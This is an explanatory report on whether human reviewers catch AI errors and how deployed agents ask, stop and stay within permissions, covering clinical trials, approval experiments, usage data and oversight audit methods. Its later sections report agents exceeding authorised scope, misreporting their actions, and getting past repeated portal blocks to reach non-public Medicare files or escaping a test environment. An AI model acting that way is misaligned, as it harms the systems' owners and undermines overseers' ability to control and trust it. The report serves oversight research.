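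In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier in three studies of an agent that finds information through a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. For the last study, they built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. Their average confidence when they wrongly accepted an answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second study, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A clinic that buys a clearer approval screen may therefore get reviewers who are quicker and more confident but not much more accurate.

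### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

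The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

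The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not protect these physicians from plausible errors. Because all of them had received the training and had access to ChatGPT, we can't tell whether the training helped or whether they would have done better without ChatGPT.

The result fits an older experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but even these readers got more than half of the ratings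 wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Whether a reviewer and an AI do better together therefore depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how well the reviewer notices its errors.

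### Physicians who check an AI's interview

The experiment most like the prescription-renewal pilot is Google's test of a system called guardrailed AMIE, reported in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The system interviews a patient by text but is designed not to give personal medical advice. It then drafts a clinical note, including a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician reads the draft beside the full transcript, edits it and decides whether to send the message.

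Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and 20 physicians were the reviewers. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewers did not know who or what had conducted each interview. Other physicians then judged the drafts before and after the edits.

Reviewing physicians' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnosis in 4 of 60 cases (6.7 per cent) and worsened it in 13 (21.7 per cent). The same pool of reviewers improved 20 per cent of the diagnoses drafted by early-career physicians. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI's drafts left less to improve. An automatic rater found the AI's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7 per cent of cases, compared with 53.3 per cent for the early-career physicians.

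The reviewers still made some useful edits. They consistently corrected details the system had made up and often added a referral to more urgent care. The researchers suspect that the reviewers and the judges had different ideas of what a good note is for, since some edits only shortened the text or prepared it for billing. Because nobody planted errors in the drafts, the study can't show what share of dangerous errors a physician would catch. The agreement rates from Utah don't show this either.

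Physicians spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing a case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. The reviewers said the work took considerable effort, partly because the AI's notes were long.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

Older research had already raised the possibility that a person might not improve on the AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access mostly did not benefit from the better answers available to them.

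*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. These experiments predate today's agents, but the Google study fits the pattern, since its reviewers improved weak drafts more often than strong ones.

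Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, used earlier evidence of this kind to argue that most of the 41 policies he examined rely on people to do something they can't do well. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. He wanted agencies to show that a form of oversight works before relying on it. The EU's AI Act, which became law two years later, does not go that far. Experiments since then have mostly strengthened Green's claim that people oversee algorithms poorly, but they do not support giving up on reviewers altogether, because the people in these studies stopped a large share of harmful actions.

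### Breast screening with fewer human readings

The best evidence that people can safely do less of the reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. These radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

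Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the trial's AI arm detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary arm, with 44 per cent fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. The additional cancers could be harmless ones, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported these in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI arm and 1.76 in the ordinary arm. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the standard set in advance for showing that the AI arm was not meaningfully worse.

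MASAI tested an image classifier, not an agent. The software did not interview anyone, choose its own steps or send anything to a pharmacy, and at least one radiologist still read every examination. The trial therefore doesn't show that a clinic can stop checking an agent's renewals. A clinic could find out with a similar trial that randomly assigns patients to more or less review and follows them long enough to count the harms.

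### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who rarely does the work may get worse at judging it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible polyps. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

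Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study's design cannot rule out others. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software, and the patients, the workload or the choice of who was examined without AI may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention because they were used to being prompted, which would be just as bad for the patient but easier to reverse.

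None of these studies took a comparable measurement of people who supervise agents. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. In a later phase of the Utah pilot, a physician might see one renewal in ten or fewer, and would get less practice than physicians elsewhere who still handle ordinary refill requests. To help reviewers keep their skills, a clinic could have them decide some cases from start to finish without the agent, though nobody has yet tested how many cases would be enough.

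### What improves detection

The most direct evidence supports giving reviewers the relevant facts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower when reviewers saw the full log than when they saw only the bare prompt. The facts came from software that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. Explanations are less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

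An independent second opinion can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two additions caused the improvement. The traffic light would also fail whenever the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, and physicians could come to over-trust it too.

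Reviewers who spent more time caught more errors, but none of these studies varied time on its own. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. In the purchasing experiment, reviewers with the full log took more than twice as long as those with the bare prompt, because they had more to read. Reviewers presumably can't use evidence without time to read it, but the experiments didn't measure how long they need to check a renewal.

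The evidence that training helps is mixed. General training on AI did not protect the Pakistani physicians, and programmers who often used agents were no better at finding defects than those who seldom did. Knowledge of the work itself mattered more. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups are small. Feedback looks promising. After participants saw how their first three programs had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, because they chose better checks rather than checking more often. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

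Many designers recommend showing reviewers the case before the AI's answer so that they form their own opinion first. The best test of the general idea is an online experiment with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately got a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the experience less. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar step into a diagnostic system and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assess the case independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent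 work suggests larger benefits from such collaborative designs, but a higher diagnostic score doesn't show that clinicians caught a larger share of the AI's errors. None of the experiments on approving agents' actions showed reviewers the case before the AI's answer.

Keeping reviewers' workload manageable is still only advice, because no experiment here compared reviewers who had 30 cases a day with reviewers who had 300. The volunteers in the purchasing experiment made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. Two papers give reason to expect that workload matters. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks a rise in approval rates among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Neither establishes a safe caseload, so a clinic that sets one is relying on its own judgement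 until it tests its reviewers.

### From a single answer to a long chain

A physician can check a suggested diagnosis against the case on the same page, but a manager who approves the last of an agent's twenty actions also needs to judge the nineteen before it. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about 18 per cent of twenty-step runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), and the error may have occurred many steps before the one that needs approval.

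Early errors can also spread, as the forged bank details did in the invoice example. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that an agent keeps and reuses from one that causes several later errors. The forged details could be both.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among people with the full log, 25 per cent approved a violation that was visible in the action itself, and 36 per cent approved one that depended on earlier steps. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help with twelve-step workflows in general. But when the violation depended on several steps together, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The groups are small, and the categories overlap.

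For these reasons, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works instead of only reviewing what it produces. The argument is reasonable but is not an experimental finding, and people can also have trouble paying attention during live monitoring. A long chain of steps gives people more chances to intervene than a single answer does, and these chances are useful if each checkpoint shows the reviewer something new, such as the result of a phone call to the supplier.

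Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Presumably the second system's doubtful cases were easier to pick out. A firm that chooses an agent on accuracy alone could pay for about a third more reviewing than it needed.

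### What follows for the four views

These results support requiring expertise for certain decisions more than they support simply requiring a person to make them. Expert radiologists and skilled programmers caught more errors than beginners, but they still missed many, and in the Google study experienced physicians seldom improved a good draft. Supporters of requiring a qualified person can still argue from accountability, which none of these experiments tested. If they also want fewer wrong decisions, they should prefer rules that require corroborating evidence, like California's SB 947, over rules that only require a physician to be free to disagree.

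The evidence for selective approval is stronger on information than on attention. Volunteers who saw the full log stopped about 68 per cent of unsafe requests, close to the more optimistic catch rate in the earlier arithmetic, and took a median of 39 seconds. If reviewers could sustain that performance, checking every action would be a stronger alternative, but they probably can't do so for 2,000 actions a day. Yan's participants saw fewer prompts but approved a larger share of bad actions, so a firm should not assume that reviewers will be more careful if they have fewer approvals to make. MASAI supports giving riskier cases more human attention, provided that someone has tested the risk score.

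The findings are most troubling for staged autonomy, because an agent's record is only as reliable as the reviewers who compile it. Suppose an agent gets 3 renewals in 100 wrong and the physicians notice half of them. The record will show 98.5 per cent agreement, which passes the 98 per cent threshold Utah set for Legion, but the agent's true accuracy is 97 per cent. Planting known errors among the cases would reveal the gap. If reviewers lose skill as they see fewer cases, the record will also become less reliable in the later stages, when the state relies on smaller samples.

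These studies most strongly support the organisational view, because organisations control most of what affected detection, including the approval screen and the feedback reviewers get. Software can also provide some of the protection without a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software without any people, on a benchmark of their own. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of one agent's runs that included an unsafe action fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. That is a better result than any of the approval screens achieved, though on different cases. Such a monitor depends on someone stating the limits clearly, and when it misses a violation, the reviewer's screen will not show a warning either.

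## Do deployed agents ask, stop and stay within their permissions?

Selective approval, staged autonomy and organisational oversight all depend on agents pausing when they should and on people being able to stop them. Developers document a way to stop most of the leading agents, and at least one widely used agent asks more questions as its tasks get harder. There is far less evidence that agents ask at the right moments, and in 2026 several agents went beyond what their developers had authorised.

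### What developers document about thirty agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, make changes in the outside world and handle loosely worded requests. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. Each agent had to be prominent too, for example because people searched for it at least 10,000 times or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion.

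The last requirement excludes Doctronic's renewal agent, because it does only one kind of work, and anything a firm builds only for itself. The index therefore covers products that a clinic or an accounts department might buy and adapt. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five operate a web browser or a device, and thirteen are enterprise platforms where businesses set up agents for their own workflows.

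The researchers rated autonomy on the five-level scale described earlier, from operator to observer. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions, then wait for the next prompt. Browser agents are at levels 4 and 5. After giving a task to Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent, a user cannot easily intervene until it finishes.

While an employee is designing an enterprise agent, the platform offers suggestions and the employee decides, which is level 1 or 2. Once deployed, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six of the thirteen platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, an event such as a new email can trigger an agent that then completes its task without human involvement. HubSpot's platform requires approval by default when a business creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background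 without approval.

Agents that ask for approval usually do so only before certain steps. Three coding agents request confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing a file, and four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents offer a "watch mode" that lets users monitor critical actions live, and ten give users a detailed record of each action. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a usage limit.

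### Four agents without a documented stop

Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop for four others that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. A missing stop would matter more for IBM watsonx and n8n, which are among the six platforms whose agents can run without human involvement once triggered. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A clinic using one might have to switch off its appointment reminders to stop a faulty renewal agent.

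An agent may have controls that are not publicly documented, such as a stop button described only in a manual for customers. The researchers read public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behave. They recorded "None found" when they found no public information about a feature, and "None" when they confirmed that it does not exist. Alibaba and n8n publish the code of their agent software, so a firm that runs it on its own server could at least shut the server down, though this might leave a payment half recorded. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

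A stop function described in the manual may still fail in the middle of a task. The next section explains how to test one. Buyers will find little published evidence to help them. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of them.

### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Usage data can show which of these controls people use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message.

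Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Interruptions increased as well. Users with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

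Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in. This is plausible, since someone who has just approved a step has little reason to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that there are other possible explanations, since the default setting pushes beginners towards approval and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. Anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, because the figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and the study came out five months later.

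More interruptions do not necessarily mean better oversight. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study also could not measure how many errors users let pass, which experiments with planted errors can.

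The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns are easy to watch. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Few people will watch a log closely for that long, so the users who delegate most depend heavily on the agent to stop by itself.

### What the agent stops for

Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also paused more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

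The finding is less reassuring because only 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval before acting. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21 per cent, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, and to ask for a missing password or other access in 12 per cent. An agent that stops because it has no password may still carry on when it has one that it should not use.

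Anthropic's counts leave out the runs in which the agent did not ask, so readers cannot tell from them whether it asks when it should.

Anthropic was also measuring its own product. Its model, Claude, classified the sessions and tool calls. For privacy reasons, staff could not read the underlying data to check the classifications, although they tested the method on internal data. Anthropic uses the results to argue against requiring people to approve every action, which would make its product less convenient. The figures may well be right, but an independent team with access to the same logs could verify them better than Anthropic can.

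### Irreversible actions outside software

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73 per cent figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People also seemed to be less involved in harder work, with some part in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on complex ones.

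The 0.8 per cent is a share of tool calls, and a task can contain many of them. If an agent reads 99 files and then emails the wrong customer, only 1 per cent of its actions are irreversible. The share also depends on the job. In the earlier example, 300 of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily actions were payments. If none could be recovered, the share would be 15 per cent, nearly 20 times Anthropic's average.

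Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. No other field, including finance and customer service, made up more than a few per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* highlighted this imbalance. Programmers can usually run code to check that it works and restore the old version if it doesn't, but a physician has no such test for a renewal. Anthropic has since published a report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, but it too is mainly evidence about coding.

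The sample included agents that retrieved patients' records and traded cryptocurrency, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work in a system Anthropic could not see. The data therefore cannot be used to estimate an escalation rate for hospitals or accounts departments. In Utah's pilot, the escalation rate for prescription renewals was 28 per cent, but that figure comes from a single agent that works under a detailed contract.

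### Escalating too little or too much

A high escalation rate can mean that an agent is careful or that it cannot do the job. An agent can err by deciding something a person should have decided (a missed case) or by handing over something it could have handled (a needless referral). A clinic can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a renewal and 100 of them need a physician, perhaps because of a new symptom. The clinic can choose how unsure the agent must be before it refers a patient to a physician. Each referral takes a physician five minutes. The numbers in this table are invented.

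| Setting | Necessary referrals | Missed cases | Needless referrals | Physician time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 40 | 18 | 6.5 hours |
| Middle | 85 | 15 | 90 | 14.6 hours |
| Cautious | 95 | 5 | 270 | 30.4 hours |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting catches 25 more cases and takes about 8 more hours, or 19 minutes per case. Moving from the middle to the cautious setting catches only 10 more and takes almost 16 more hours, or 95 minutes per case. If a physician costs $120 an hour, each of those last 10 cases costs $190 to catch, which is cheap if a missed case can put someone in hospital. But the clinic may not have another 16 hours of physician time, and patients referred needlessly could run out of tablets while they wait.

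Physicians see every needless referral and can complain about it. In Utah, they judged 31 per cent of escalations overly cautious. But a missed case goes unnoticed unless someone checks the renewals that the agent approved, and a staged scheme gradually reduces those checks. A clinic that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to make its agent less cautious.

No setting helps when the agent is confidently wrong, so the clinic would still need fixed checkpoints for certain drugs or symptoms. Giving the agent better evidence, such as the patient's health record, could reduce both kinds of mistake.

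### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI met a similar trade-off when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 for complex work with little human help. In late September, the company said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

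The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles remains difficult. For an invoice agent, a locked record may be a technical fault or a deliberate limit, and a more persistent agent may try to work around both.

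The decision shows that a developer's own tests can find this problem before release, and that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor at staying within limits. A firm that replaces its agent's model should therefore test again whether the agent asks for permission, even if the new version completes more tasks. The news reports do not give how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, so the decision is little evidence of how often agents already on the market do so. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, though only in simulations.

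GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, so a manager who relied on such a model would need to check its summary of the day's payments against the bank's record.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files that included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The agent's task in an internal test was to find information about public spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

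Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from documents the government released to parliament. The agent got into Services Australia's portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia. The agency noticed the email the next day, confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

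Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the access to 18 June, 84 days before the email. OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. The company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long". OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

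Review after the fact found the incident, but the agent had finished long before. The case also exposes a gap in most oversight arrangements. Services Australia had not deployed the agent, so it could not set the agent's permissions, read its logs or switch it off, and it depended on OpenAI to notice and report the intrusion. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that officials will consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but that the review itself creates no new duty.

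OpenAI detected a different incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI had meant to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An invoice agent that makes ten decisions a minute would make 1,500 in two and a half hours. A quick alert is of limited use unless someone on duty has the authority to act on it or the software can pause the agent automatically.

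### From internal tests to a clinic or an office

None of these agents was working for an ordinary customer. The one that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the September agent was still in training. In July, other OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A clinic would normally use a released product with far fewer tools. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the known incidents, because OpenAI searched an enormous number of runs to find them and has said it may find more.

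The Medicare case is still relevant to ordinary deployments because the agent was doing a mundane task, looking up health spending, and nobody had asked it to break into anything. A firm cannot assume that its agent will respect limits just because the goal is harmless. The firm may also take longer than OpenAI did to notice a breach, since it is unlikely to have a security team that searches old runs for misbehaviour.

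The case also shows that agents can bypass limits in the surrounding software, although these limits are still much stronger than instructions to the agent. The portal's software blocked the agent repeatedly, but the agent found a way past it. A firm can add a second safeguard by treating repeated refusals as a warning. For example, if the bank portal rejects the invoice agent three times in a row, the software could suspend the agent's access until a person finds out what it was trying to do.

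## How to check that oversight works

A clinic can have a written oversight policy, a trained physician and a working stop button and still send out most of its agent's bad prescription renewals. An inspector has to check separately whether the arrangement exists on paper, whether the physician can act on a problem, and whether the physician notices errors. The first check takes an afternoon of reading the policy. The second requires watching someone refuse a renewal or switch the agent off. The third requires an experiment, because the clinic's records look the same whether a renewal was sound or the physician missed an error in it.

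*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the available methods on a scale from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, reviewers would oversee the system for a set period while researchers counted how often they detected bad outputs and correctly overrode them. Checklists need few resources, while experiments need people who know how to run them, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

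Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. A physician who attended the training, has a stop button and signs everything would pass all three items above. For high-stakes work, it would be safer to run the experiment even when the checklist results are good.

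Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three levels of ambition: people take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or intervene so well that people and AI together outperform either alone. A clinic could reach only the lowest level, so a successful stop drill is weak evidence that its physicians read the interviews.

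### What a regulator and a research seminar ask for

A guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), sets out practical measures for providers and deployers to meet Article 14 of the AI Act. It uses two invented examples, a smart insulin pump and a system that decides how much aid a family receives. The guide came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the EU's recent amendments.

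The most useful measure is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff trust the system too much.

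AESIA also wants a way to deactivate the system immediately, a continuity plan for the work it was doing, and a record of the action the system proposed and the action a person finally took. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends human approval before the system acts. It advises against relying on review after the fact, because the harm may be hard to reverse. AESIA calls this kind of review "human on the loop", a term others use for live monitoring.

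The guide ends with a list of 32 documents for providers and deployers to prepare. One is a manual describing the forced-error mode, but none covers the results of using it. The guide also sets no pass mark or number of test cases. A company could therefore produce all 32 documents without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a week-long research seminar held in Germany in 2025, which also led to the framework by Gaube and colleagues. According to the participants, effective oversight requires reviewers to have access to the relevant information, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A tired physician may lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on the number of approvals may have the wrong intentions, but a list of documents would show neither problem.

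The seminar's proposed measures go further than the Spanish guide, particularly in comparing the system's performance with and without oversight.

| Question | AESIA's guide | The seminar's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Does the arrangement exist on paper? | 32 documents, including a governance model and the chosen level of autonomy | Documentation, costs and overall indicators of success |
| Could the reviewer act? | Ways to override and deactivate the system; training with an assessment | Reviewers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload; time taken to resolve a problem |
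| Does the reviewer catch errors? | Forced errors in a test environment | Wrong outputs detected and overridden; performance with and without oversight |

The seminar set no thresholds either. Its legal working group concluded that deciding how much oversight is enough requires a value judgement as well as legal criteria. For example, if a clinic finds that its physicians miss a quarter of serious errors, someone still has to decide whether patients should accept that rate.

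### Standards still in draft

A technical standard could eventually fill some of these gaps. If the European Commission formally adopts a standard for the AI Act, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. It has one clause on making reviewers aware of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause would improve on the awareness duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) count that duty among the parts of the Act that will be hard to enforce.

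Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, cases where nobody can intervene in real time, overloaded reviewers, and the functions for overriding, reversing and safely stopping a system. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so its requirements may change.

An international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment as a draft until February 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so a firm that cites it would still need its own evidence that reviewers catch errors.

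### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Many organisations already record the override rate. It is easy to collect, and it can be badly misleading.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals and 2 per cent are wrong. Reviewer A catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the sound proposals. Reviewer B catches no errors and wrongly rejects 4.22 per cent of the sound ones.

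| Out of 10,000 proposals | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected | 120 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 294 of 9,800 | 414 of 9,800 |
| Override rate | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Errors that get through | 80 (0.8%) | 200 (2%) |

A manager who saw only the override rates would think A and B were equally careful. But B might be an accounts clerk who sends back every invoice with a missing reference number and never checks the bank account.

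The override rate combines three quantities:

*override rate = (share of proposals that are wrong × share of errors caught) + (share that are sound × share of sound proposals rejected)*

The firm usually knows only the overall refusal rate. If it rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the agent may have got worse, the reviewers may have got better at spotting errors, or they may be refusing more of everything.

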